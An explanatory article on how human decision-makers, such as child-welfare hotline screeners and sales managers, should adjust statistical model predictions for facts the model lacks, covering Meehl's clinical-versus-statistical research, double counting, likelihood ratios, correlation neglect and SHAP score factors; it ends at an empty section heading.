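# How people adjust algorithmic predictions for what the model does not know

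## What is unmodelled context, and why does a prediction need adjusting for it?

Many organisations make predictions about individual cases in two steps. A statistical model computes an estimate from recorded data, then a person who knows something about the case reads the estimate and makes the final prediction or decision. Some child-welfare hotlines in the United States work this way. When someone calls to report that a child may be at risk, a call screener decides whether the agency should investigate. The screener sees a score that a model has computed from administrative records about the child and the family. Agencies in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and in Colorado have worked with such models. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) treat the hotline as a typical case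 of divided information, in which the model draws on large quantities of records but only the screener has heard the call.

Unmodelled context consists of facts that bear on the outcome of a case but are not among the model's inputs, for whatever reason, such as what the caller said. Holstein and colleagues call these facts "unobservables", a term from machine learning. Some are hard to write down, since a screener could hardly reduce a conversation to entries in a form without losing much of what mattered. Others are already recorded in a database. In one of Holstein and colleagues' examples, an algorithm predicts whether a comatose patient will recover after cardiac arrest using only recordings of the brain's electrical activity, although the physician may also have a series of ordinary test results. Unmodelled context is therefore a broader category than intuition or bedside impressions.

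### How a model arrives at a prediction

To build a model for the hotline, developers collect past referrals. Each referral has features, which are the recorded facts that the model uses as inputs, such as the child's age or the number of earlier referrals. It also has an outcome, which is what happened afterwards. A typical outcome is whether an investigation ended with the child's placement outside the home. Training searches for the rule that turns the features of past cases into estimates as close as possible to their outcomes. In the simplest models, the rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results, and training finds those numbers. The developers then apply the rule to new cases, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

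A model that predicts whether an event will happen produces a risk score, which is a probability or a number that ranks cases by probability. If the outcome is a quantity, such as the price of a house or next month's sales of a product, the model produces a forecast. Both describe what has tended to happen in cases with the same features, so a sound model can still give the wrong figure for a particular case.

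Suppose the agency has investigated 100 past referrals with exactly the same recorded features as a new one, and 30 of them ended in placement. A well-trained model would give the new referral a score of 30%. In 20 of the 100, the caller had described a fresh injury, and 14 of those 20 ended in placement, compared with 16 of the other 80. A screener should therefore put the risk at 70% if the caller describes a fresh injury, and at 20% if the whole call includes no mention of one. The model's score of 30% is not a mistake in either case, because its data don't include the injury and the score is an average across referrals with and without one.

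The adjustment is the difference between the person's final prediction and the model's, here 40 points upwards or 10 points downwards. If the screener has to choose between two actions and chooses the one the score does not recommend, the decision is an override. In practice, nobody has the table that would split the 100 referrals by what the caller said. If the agency had it, the developers could make the injury a feature of the model, and the screener would not need to adjust for it.

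The training data also lack outcomes for referrals that screeners decided not to investigate, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Statistical corrections exist, but Holstein and colleagues observe that they depend on the assumption that the people who made the earlier decisions saw nothing relevant that the model lacks. That assumption is doubtful at a hotline, because the screeners heard the calls.

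### Four reasons for a gap

A screener who reads a score of 30% but believes the risk is 60% may have any of four reasons for the difference. The most familiar is that the records lack a relevant fact, such as the content of the call. Holstein and colleagues describe field studies in which teachers checked an AI system's real-time recommendations against what they could see and hear in the classroom, including students' body language and students' own accounts of what they found hard. The teachers often then reinterpreted the recommendation or judged it irrelevant to the situation.

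A recorded value may also be wrong or out of date. The records might place a violent former partner at the family's address when he moved out a year ago, and the caller, a neighbour, might mention this. The score is then a reasonable estimate for the household as it was before he left. The records used to train the model presumably contained out-of-date entries too, so training will have given this kind of entry somewhat less weight. That allows for the usual rate of error, but not for the screener's knowledge that this particular entry is false. If the neighbour is right, that knowledge justifies an adjustment.

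Some events are too rare for the model to have learned from. For example, the records may correctly show that a flood has destroyed the family's town, but only four families in the training data had been through anything similar. No training method can establish from four cases how much the flood matters, so the model will either ignore it or give it a weight that mostly reflects chance. A person who understands what losing a home does to a family may be able to improve the prediction, even though the flood is recorded in the data.

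The remaining possibility is that the screener has the same facts as the model but weighs them differently. Four earlier referrals, for example, may look more alarming to the screener than the score implies. This does not justify an adjustment, largely because training measures how much each recorded fact has counted in the past, across more cases than any one person sees, and people are poor at doing the same in their heads. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), extracts of which appear in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the University of Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl described skilled readers of case files who could judge individual factors but not combine them into a useful prediction. The readers rated a number of fairly complex factors from initial interviews. A crude index combining their ratings correlated at 0.52 with later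 ratings of the cases' progress, in 47 cases that had not been used to construct it. When the same readers made overall predictions from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity, and they did not agree with one another.

A model's prediction can also be wrong because its rule is a bad one. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) note in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* that an expert may outperform a class of models by using information outside their inputs, by using a rule that no model in the class can express, or both. But if a screener has found a better way to weigh earlier referrals, the improvement applies to every family with earlier referrals, and the sensible response is to test it on past cases and rebuild the model. Adjusting a single case is appropriate only when something about that case sets it apart from others with the same features.

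### Meehl's broken leg

The standard example comes from Meehl's book. A formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should set the formula aside, and Meehl, a leading advocate of formulas, fully accepted this. The formula would also be hard to fix in advance, because very few of the people whose habits it is based on will have had a broken leg at the time, and no one could list all the other unusual events that might keep someone at home.

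The broken-leg example is persuasive partly because it favours the observer so strongly. Any two people would agree that the leg is broken. The injury almost settles whether the man will go out that evening, and it has almost nothing to do with what the formula already contains, such as his age or past attendance. A counsellor's sense that a student is well motivated has none of these properties. How often real cases resemble the broken leg is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence Meehl assembled in the same book made it controversial.

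Meehl had found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical procedure. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate or more accurate. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, note that the exception had inflated test statistics and should have counted as a draw. Meehl was cautious in his conclusions, because nearly all of the studies dealt with predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from serious mental illness, and they gave little information about how skilled the clinicians were.

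These studies are most informative about unmodelled context when the clinicians knew more than the formula. Sarbin compared forecasts of first-term grades for 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk entered each student's high school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation. The counsellors had both numbers, an interviewer's notes, further tests of interests, personality and achievement, and an eight-page form filled in by the student. They also interviewed each student themselves. Among the women, the counsellors' predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.69 and the equation's at 0.70. Among the men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl's book reports no significant difference between the methods, whereas Grove and Meehl describe the gap among the men as significant. On either reading, the additional information gave the counsellors no advantage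 over the equation.

In Melton's study of 543 first-year students, fourteen counsellors interviewed students for 45 minutes to an hour before predicting their grades. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. Some counsellors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, and their adjustments tended to make it less accurate, although the difference was only of borderline significance.

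The pattern held through four decades of further research. Grove and Meehl report on 136 studies of health and human behaviour, counting a study as a win for one side only if the difference was appreciable, on the order of a 60% hit rate against 50%. Of these, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the clinician. In most of the studies the clinicians had all of the formula's information plus more, and the formula never had more than they did. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute them to sampling error and the clinicians' extra information. They add that this information probably also helped clinicians draw level in many of the 64 even studies. This suggests that the additional facts were worth something, but that the clinicians lost at least as much by combining facts badly as they gained from having more of them.

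These studies mostly compare a person with a formula, each predicting alone, so they do not settle whether a person can improve on a formula by correcting it. Grove and Meehl dismissed the suggestion of using both. They argued that if an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school, and the dean's committee predicts from the same facts that he will do badly, the school must still either admit or reject him. This argument is hard to fault when both predictions rest on the same facts. It is weaker when the committee has learned something that the equation lacks, and weaker still when the output is a probability or a sales figure, which a person can adjust by degrees.

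More recent evidence indicates that some experts do hold useful facts of this kind. Alur and colleagues studied 2,893 patients who came to the emergency rooms of a large academic hospital system with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, an established risk score for such patients, has nine inputs. Among patients with identical values on all nine, whom no formula using only those inputs could tell apart, the physicians' decisions about whom to admit still helped, on average, to predict who would suffer an adverse event. The physicians must have been using other information, either from the rest of the medical record or from the bedside. Yet algorithmic risk scores were highly competitive with the physicians in overall accuracy. Meehl's tally therefore does not settle the matter, because a person may predict no better than a formula and still have useful information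 that the formula lacks.

It is hard to adjust for this context without also making unwarranted adjustments. Meehl worried that people who accepted the broken-leg case would go on to see such exceptions everywhere. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), which he wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, argues that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula identify too many exceptions, and so overturn more correct conclusions than wrong ones. The three thought that clinicians might gain an advantage by departing from the formula less often, but regarded this as a conjecture that needed proper study.

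### What a good adjustment requires

The person first has to notice the fact and see that it bears on the outcome. This takes no skill when the fact is a broken leg. A telephone screener, though, has to pick out the one relevant remark from a long and perhaps confused account and ignore the rest. Sarbin's counsellors knew a student's hobbies, magazines and number of siblings, but probably few of these details deserved any weight once the test score and school record were known.

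The person also has to know whether the model already reflects the fact. In research that Holstein and colleagues review, screeners told interviewers that they were unsure which information the model had and wanted more help finding out. Even a complete list of the features would not fully answer the question. Suppose a caller mentions frequent police visits, and the model has no police data. If families the police visit often also tend to have many earlier referrals, which the model does count, the score already includes much of the added risk. A screener who raises the estimate by the full amount is double counting, which means adjusting for a fact whose effect the model already captures through related features.

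Finally, the person has to judge how large the effect is. The broken leg is again an unusually easy case, because it reduces the probability of a trip to the cinema nearly to zero. A neighbour's remark that a child often seems hungry might justify an adjustment of 5 percentage points or 30, and the screener has no table that gives the right figure. Melton's counsellors had up to an hour with each student to form this kind of judgement, and the grades they predicted were, on the whole, too high.

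## How far should a prediction move when a person knows something the model does not?

The right adjustment is the expected outcome given everything known about the case, minus the model's prediction. Let x stand for the features, u for the unmodelled context, Y for the outcome and m(x) for the model's prediction. Then

right adjustment = E[Y | x, u] − m(x),

where E[Y | x, u] is the average outcome among cases with the same features and the same context. For the hotline referral with a fresh injury, this is 70% minus 30%, or 40 points.

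Because the target is an average, a correct adjustment can still leave the prediction far from what happens. A screener who puts the risk at 70% is not wrong just because the child stays at home, since three in ten such children do. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* that many evaluations of people working with AI score decisions by how they turned out, when the fairer comparison is with the best result anyone could have achieved from the information available at the time.

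If the model's prediction is the correct average for cases with the same features, the right adjustments to those cases cancel out. At the hotline, 20 upward adjustments of 40 points balance 80 downward adjustments of 10 points. The downward adjustments are easy to overlook, because a reported injury is more noticeable than the lack of one. A screener who adds 40 points whenever she hears of an injury, and otherwise leaves the score alone, will overestimate the risk by an average of 8 points across the 100 referrals.

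### A forecast with one missing fact

Suppose that demand for a product follows the equation

demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B,

where A and B measure two influences on sales. The company's database contains A, but only the manager knows B. Suppose also that B can be positive or negative and averages zero whatever the value of A. A model trained on past values of A and demand will then learn the rule 131 + 1.6A, because the effects of B average out.

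When A is 50, the model predicts 211. If the manager knows that B is 100, expected demand is 286 and the right adjustment is 75. The adjustment would still be 75 if A were 200 and the model predicted 451, so the manager should not calculate it as a percentage of the forecast. In other problems, the effect of the missing fact depends on the features. A broken leg lowers a 90% chance of going to the cinema by about 90 percentage points, but it can't lower a 5% chance by more than 5.

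The manager may also be unsure of B. If B has a 60% chance of being 100 and a 40% chance of being zero, its expected value is 60 and the right adjustment is 45. Similarly, if a caller may be mistaken about what happened, the right adjustment is usually smaller than it would be if the story were certainly true.

### Double counting

The calculation changes if A and B are related. The model still has no data on B, but its predictions now include whatever B usually contributes at each value of A. The right adjustment becomes

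0.75 × (B − the average B among cases with the same A).

Suppose that B averages 15 when A is 80. The model then predicts 131 + 128 + 11.25, or 270.25, where 11.25 is the average contribution of B. If a manager learns that B is 15, the right adjustment is zero, because the prediction already includes that contribution. A manager who reasons that each unit of B is worth 0.75 and adds 11.25 counts the effect of B twice and gets 281.5. If B is zero, the right adjustment is −11.25. If B is 100, the right adjustment is 63.75, compared with 75 if the average were zero.

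The manager therefore needs to know both how much each unit of B matters and what B usually is in cases with the same features. Experience in the trade may teach the effect of B, but the usual value is harder to find because it requires a comparison with other cases that look the same in the database. Inspecting the model's rule would not reveal it either. If the average B rises steadily with A, from zero at A = 50 to 15 at A = 80, the model will learn the rule 112.25 + 1.975A. The rule shows only the combined weight of 1.975, of which 1.6 is A's own effect and 0.375 comes from B.

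All of this assumes that the model has learned the averages correctly. If the relationship between A and B is curved, for example, a weighted sum can't fit it and will include too much of B's effect at some values of A and too little at others.

### Adjusting a risk score

Probabilities need a different calculation, since adding the same number of points to every score would push some of them past 100%. Odds are easier to work with. They compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the person has noticed a fact and, among cases with the same features, that fact is three times as common when the outcome happens as when it does not. The odds triple to 3 to 9, which is a risk of 25%.

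Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 cases with a score of 10%, 10 have the outcome and 90 do not. If the fact is present in 6 of the 10 (60%) and 18 of the 90 (20%), then 24 cases have the fact, and 6 of those 24, or 25%, have the outcome. Only 4 of the other 76 have the outcome, so learning that the fact is absent should lower the risk to about 5%.

Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 raises a risk of 1% to about 3%, a risk of 50% to 75% and a risk of 90% to 96%. A screener who has learned to add 15 points for a certain kind of remark will therefore adjust by the wrong amount at most scores.

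The comparison has to hold the features fixed because the score already reflects them. Likelihood ratios often serve a different purpose. For example, *Understanding the predictive value of continuous markers for censored survival data* starts from how common an event is in the whole population, so its ratio compares everyone who has the event with everyone who does not. Applying such a ratio to a model's score is another way to double count.

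The police visits from the earlier hotline example show how large the error can be. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 families, 200 have many earlier referrals and a 50% risk of placement, and 800 have few earlier referrals and a 5% risk. Police have visited 60% of the families with many referrals and 10% of those with few. Within each group, visits are equally common whether or not a placement follows. Across all 1,000 families, police have visited 46% of those that end in placement (64 of 140) and 16% of those that do not (136 of 860), so visits appear to be almost three times as common before a placement. A screener who applied that ratio to a score of 50% would raise it to 74%. The right adjustment is zero, because visits do not help predict the outcome among families with the same referral history.

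Real visits would probably provide some further information, so the right ratio would be above 1. It could even exceed the overall ratio if police tended to visit families whose other features indicated a low risk.

Few people could state such a ratio from experience, and even statisticians with records have trouble estimating one. In *Improving prediction models with new markers*, Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues (2016) tried to add a newer marker, the Prostate Health Index, to a calculator that estimates the probability that a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The calculator uses a blood test (PSA), the size of the prostate and a physical examination. The researchers multiplied its odds by a likelihood ratio for the new marker, calculated with those three predictors held fixed. They estimated the ratio from patients at one of five European sites, which had between 108 and 446 patients each,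 and tested the result at the other four.

Adding the marker raised the probability that the calculator would give a patient with cancer a higher risk than a patient without cancer from 0.69 to 0.74. But the predicted risks, which were already too extreme, became more so. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and lower when high risks are too high and low risks too low, fell from 0.77 to 0.61. A simpler version of the ratio, which required estimating 6 quantities instead of 10, gave a slope of 0.74. In simulations, the full version also produced exaggerated predictions when only 100 patients had the marker measured. Someone who relies on a dozen remembered cases is likely to misjudge the ratio by more than this, and so has good reason to move it closer to 1.

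A correct adjustment may also leave the decision unchanged. Guo and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella, where getting wet is a loss of 100 and carrying the umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50. The umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above one in three. A fact that raises the chance from 10% to 25% improves the forecast but does not change the decision. A second fact with a ratio of 3 would raise the chance to 50% and change the decision, provided that its ratio is still 3 among days when the first fact is present.

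### How wrong an adjustment can be and still help

Few people will adjust a prediction by exactly the right amount, so it matters how much error is tolerable. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, provide a way to work this out for a person who has some information of her own and then receives a model's prediction. Her accuracy improves by the value of what the model's information adds to her own, minus the loss from combining the two badly.

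The value of the model's prediction is how much it would reduce expected error if a perfect reasoner combined it with what the person knows. With squared error, the loss is the average squared distance between the person's final prediction and the best prediction possible from both sources. The manager who counted B twice was 11.25 units from the best forecast, which adds about 127 to the expected squared error. Assistance makes the person's predictions worse when the loss exceeds the value.

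An organisation that already has a model can use the same subtraction to work out whether people should adjust its predictions. The gain over the model alone is the value of the context the model lacks, minus the same loss from combining that context badly with the prediction. Guo and colleagues' measure of complementary information also works in both directions. It measures how much the best possible decisions improve when the human's judgements are added to the model's predictions, or when the model's predictions are added to the human's judgements.

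With squared errors, an adjustment in the right direction therefore improves the expected accuracy in a single case as long as it is less than twice the right size. If the right adjustment is 75, a manager who adds 30 is still 45 short, and one who adds 120 is 45 over, but both are closer than the model, which was 75 short. Adding 150 is no better than doing nothing. If the right adjustment is zero, as it was for the typical case with B = 15, any adjustment makes the expected accuracy worse. Someone who is confident about the direction but unsure of the size therefore has a reason to adjust moderately.

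Some theories rule out this kind of improvement. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work with error rates instead of information. They assume that, for each type of case, the error of a person using an algorithm lies somewhere between the person's own error and the algorithm's. The combination can then have a lower average error than both only by relying more on the person for some types of case and more on the algorithm for others. In one of their examples, the person's error is 1.15 on half of the cases and 0.35 on the rest, and the algorithm's is 0.2 and 0.8. Relying more on whichever is better for each type lowers the average error to 0.45, compared with 0.75 for the person alone and 0.5 for the algorithm alone. This describes a way to divide cases between two forecasters, but it does not cover a manager who adds B to a forecast that already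 contains A and so predicts the same case better than either fact alone would allow.

### When ignoring overlap makes assistance harmful

Amin and colleagues use their framework mainly to study double counting, which they call correlation neglect. In one example, a disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the patients who have it and raise a false alarm for 1% of those who do not. A positive verdict from one of them puts the probability of disease at 6.5%. If both are positive and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%. This is the odds calculation again, with a ratio of 70 applied twice. But if the AI system reads the same X-ray as the doctor and always reaches the same verdict, its agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who took the agreement for independent confirmation would overestimate the probability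 of disease by more than 75 percentage points.

To study the cases in between, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of cues, each a noisy indication of the outcome. The person has some of the cues, the model has some, and each averages its own. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person already has, so the model's prediction is entirely new to her at λ = 0 and adds nothing new at λ = 1. In their analysis, the person treats the prediction as entirely new whatever the overlap. They cite evidence that radiologists and others make this error.

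Her expected squared error has an exact formula. Write h for the precision of the person's information, m for the precision of the model's and p for the precision of what anyone would expect before seeing either. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so better information has a higher precision, and the precisions of independent sources add up. If T = p + h + m, the error is

1/T + 2λm/T².

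The error would be 1/T if the two sources were independent. The rest of the error comes from their overlap, which leaves less new information and causes shared cues to be counted twice.

When λ is below one half, therefore, even a weak model helps, because more than half of its information is new to the person. When λ is above one half, the model helps only if its precision exceeds (2λ − 1)(p + h), and a weaker model makes the person less accurate than she was alone. The table shows the expected squared error, so lower numbers are better. It uses Amin and colleagues' formulas with an overlap of 0.6 and with p and h both equal to 1.

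| Model's precision | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model, ignoring overlap | Best possible use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak model makes the person slightly less accurate, although a perfect reasoner would gain a little from it. When the model is as precise as the person, the combination is more accurate than either alone. With the strongest model, the person is more accurate than she was alone but less accurate than the model, so the organisation would do better to use the model's prediction unadjusted. For these values of p and h, the unadjusted model becomes more accurate than the combination at a model precision of about 1.2. If the overlap were above 0.75, no model would produce a combination more accurate than both the person and the model.

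Amin and colleagues conclude that if people go on ignoring the overlap, models will eventually improve enough to do better alone than with human adjustments. But someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse than the model alone, although in the last row of the table she would improve on it by less than 1%.

The analysis makes strong assumptions. The cues are normally distributed and, given the outcome, independent of one another. The person knows exactly how precise her own information and the model's are, and her only mistake is to ignore the overlap between the two. It also assumes that, without the model, she makes the best possible use of what she knows. Meehl's readers of case files did not, and for people like them the comparison with the "person alone" will make assistance look worse than it is. Amin and colleagues leave overconfidence, aversion to algorithms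 and learning from repeated use for later work.

The broken-leg case also fits the basic model poorly, because all cues in that model are equally informative, and the extension to unequal cues requires that no single cue dominate. The share of cues that a person and an algorithm have in common is a reasonable summary of their overlap when the person has many small impressions of a case, as a counsellor does after an interview. It is a poor guide when she has one decisive fact, since the algorithm may include nearly everything else she knows and still be badly wrong.

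How much overlap there is in practice, and whether people ignore it, are empirical questions. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same research group, addresses these questions. It considers yes-or-no decisions and allows the person to be partly aware of the overlap and to give the AI's evidence more or less weight than it deserves. In this setting, distrust can protect people who ignore overlap. Someone who gives the AI its full weight as an independent source can be harmed once the overlap exceeds 0.5, but at half that weight, the risk of harm begins only at 0.75.

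Kong and colleagues then estimated these quantities from ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI model's response. The models were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, far below the level at which double counting could do harm. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data were inconsistent with workers ignoring the overlap completely, but Kong and colleagues could not determine how far workers allowed for it. By this analysis, the workers' larger error was to give the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have. Assistance still raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%, although GPT-4o alone scored 88% and the workers who used it scored 85%.

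The estimate of a quarter assumes that workers could know how reliable the AI was on each question. Kong and colleagues measured this reliability from up to 50 repeated answers, but each worker saw only one. They also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's using the worker's stated confidence and the measured reliability. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers' ability to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, so some of what they classify as too little trust may have been justified doubt about particular answers.

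## What do score factors tell the person making the adjustment?

Anyone adjusting a prediction needs to know what is already in it. Many systems therefore show score factors, a list of the features that raised or lowered one particular prediction, with the size of each contribution. Suppose a hotline model gives scores from 1 to 20. The average is 8 and a new referral scores 11. The screen might account for the difference like this:

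| Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average score | 8 |
| Child is an infant | +4 |
| Few past referrals | −1 |
| Score for this referral | 11 |

The factors' contributions add up to the difference between this score and the average score. A person who doesn't know how the software calculates the contributions can easily misread them.

### Contributions in a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the case's value and the average value. Suppose the model's rule is

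score = 5 + 5 × infant + 0.5 × past referrals,

where "infant" is 1 for a child under one year old and 0 for anyone older. One referred child in five is an infant, so the average of that feature is 0.2, and the average family has 4 past referrals. This child is an infant, which contributes 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 4. The family has 2 past referrals, which contribute 0.5 × (2 − 4) = −1.

Under this rule, every past referral raises the score, but the family's two referrals are shown as lowering it because two is fewer than the usual four. For a family with four referrals, the contribution would be zero, even though the model counts referrals in every case. A small contribution may therefore mean only that the case is typical on that factor.

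The group that supplies the average is also a choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey of these methods, describes most contributions as associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, the set of cases used for comparison. Suppose the software compares this child only with other infants, whose families average one past referral because there has been less time for reports to accumulate. The starting point is then 10.5, being an infant contributes nothing, and the two referrals contribute +0.5. The score is still 11, but the two referrals now count as a worrying factor instead of a reassuring one.

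### The Shapley method for other models

Many models are not weighted sums, and in these the effect of one feature can depend on another. For example, few past referrals might be reassuring about a ten-year-old but less so about an infant. A feature then has no single coefficient to multiply. The most widely used solution is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who contributed.

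SHAP starts from the average prediction and sets the features to the case's values one at a time, recording the change in the average prediction at each step. Suppose the average is 8 across all referrals, 11.5 with only the child's age set, 6.5 with only the referral history set, and 11 with both. Setting the age adds 3.5 if it comes first and 4.5 if it comes second. Because the order matters, SHAP averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

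| Order | Infant | Few past referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| Referrals first | +4.5 | −1.5 |
| Average of the two | +4 | −1 |

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the general formula. With n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the average prediction with those features set to the case's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always one half, as in the table.

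The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, so software usually needs a shortcut. For a weighted sum, it can multiply each feature's coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its average. For models built from decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no tests, it can use a fast, exact algorithm. For other models, it often estimates the contributions from a sample of feature orders.

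The definition of v(S) also depends on which referral histories the software uses when it sets the child's age and lets the history vary. It can draw histories from all families or only from families with infants. Using all families isolates how the model uses each input. Using only families with infants also includes in age's contribution what age indicates about the referral history, so a feature that the model ignores can still receive a contribution. *ExplainerPFN* (a 2026 paper on estimating contributions without access to the model) makes a related distinction between explanations "true to the model" and "true to the data". A screener who wants to know whether the model uses a fact needs an explanation that is true to the model.

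The units can also be hard to interpret. If a model produces probabilities, the software often calculates contributions in log odds, where +1.1 means that a factor triples the odds. As with the likelihood ratios described earlier, the same contribution changes the probability by a different number of percentage points at different levels of risk.

### What a user can do with the list

The simplest use of score factors is to correct a wrong value. Suppose the screener learns that the family used a different surname until last year and that nobody had linked the older records, so the count of two referrals is too low. In the weighted sum, removing the contribution of −1 gives a score of 12, which is what the model would predict for an infant whose family had the average number of referrals. If the screener finds that there were six referrals, the contribution becomes +1 and the score becomes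 13.

For the second model, this subtraction is only an approximation. Removing −1 again gives 12, but that model's average prediction with only the child's age set was 11.5. The two differ because part of the contribution came from the combination of age and referrals. Entering the corrected value and running the model again is safer, if the system allows it.

The list can also prevent some double counting. If a caller mentions that the child is eight months old, the screener can see that age has already added four points. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, gives an example from retail. Prophet, a forecasting program, predicted sales of about 70 for a food product on 30 May 2016. It started from a general level of 72, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for Memorial Day. Without this list, a manager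 who knew a holiday was coming might have raised the forecast to account for it a second time.

A third use of score factors is to find out why the person and the model disagree. Suppose the screener expected a score of 16. If she thinks the child's being an infant should add nine points instead of four, she is only weighing a recorded fact differently, which does not justify an adjustment. If she is concerned about a threat the caller overheard, and nothing on the list of factors resembles it, she may have found unmodelled context.

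People may need to see how much each fact contributes to the score, as well as the fact itself. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, describe a doctor who predicts a patient's risk from up to three independent tests. The correct weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Without any test results, her expected squared error is 0.14. If she sees only the first test, which is the most informative, the error rises to 0.30 because she gives it far too much weight. The error is lowest, at 0.0925, when she sees only the other two.

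An algorithm that only pointed the doctor to the most important fact would therefore make her prediction worse. A factor list could avoid this by showing the size of the fact's effect, provided she accepts the figure. But the list has no figure for a fact the model lacks, so she still has to judge that fact's effect herself.

### What the list leaves out

A factor list covers the model's inputs but does not show what is missing from them, such as any information about the call. The screener has to identify these gaps by comparing the list with everything she has heard, and noticing an omission is harder than reacting to a factor on the screen.

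*Explanations are a Means to an End*, a 2025 paper on measuring the value of explanations, starts from the best decision anyone could make using the model's features. An explanation of those features can't lead to a better decision than that unless the person also has private information. In the paper's example, the explanations added little information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, but the decisions reflected useful information missing from the explanations.

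Even if a fact is missing from the list, the model may have captured most of its effect through other features. For their house-price experiment, Holstein and colleagues built a model that lacked three features, each of which strongly predicted price on its own. Adding the rating of the house's materials and finish improved the model's accuracy by 6.23%, and adding the number of bathrooms improved it by a further 4.64%. Adding the type of heating improved it by only 0.80%, because features such as those already in the model carried most of the same information. Someone who noticed that heating was missing and adjusted for the full price difference between heating types would have counted much of that difference twice.

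A factor list for the earlier sales forecast would have the same problem, because the forecast's weight on A included the usual effect of B. If the average A is 50, the list shows a contribution of 59.25 from A for a case with A = 80, but it doesn't show that 11.25 of this comes from B.

This is also why contributions are not causes. If the company chose to raise A from 50 to 80 and B stayed the same, sales would rise by 48, not 59.25. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that contributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions, which hold even more rarely. Likewise, if neighbours stopped reporting a family, its score would fall over time relative to families with more reports, but that would not make the family safer.

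When two features are closely related, the division of credit between them can be arbitrary. Suppose the records also count past investigations, and every family in the training data has had as many investigations as referrals. A weighted sum could give referrals a weight of 0.5 and ignore investigations. It could also give each a weight of 0.25, or give referrals 2 and investigations −1.5. All three versions make identical predictions, but their lists for a family with two of each look very different:

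| Weights on referrals and investigations | Contribution of referrals | Contribution of investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 and −1.5 | −4 | +3 |

In the first version, a screener might conclude that the model had overlooked the family's investigations. In the third, a short history of investigations seems alarming. Only the total of −1 is the same in every version, so it makes sense to add up the contributions of related features before interpreting them. Real features are seldom identical, but the more closely they move together, the less the data determine how to divide the credit between them.

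Score factors also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (a 2026 study of 93,510 comparisons) found that equivalent predictions from different models could be attributed to different features. Feature rankings agreed perfectly between models of the same type trained on the same data, but often disagreed between models of different types, such as weighted sums and decision trees. The study attributes this disagreement partly to how the models handle combinations of features. An agency that replaced one type with another could therefore change the reasons its screeners see without making the scores more accurate.

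### Sibyl and the child-welfare screeners

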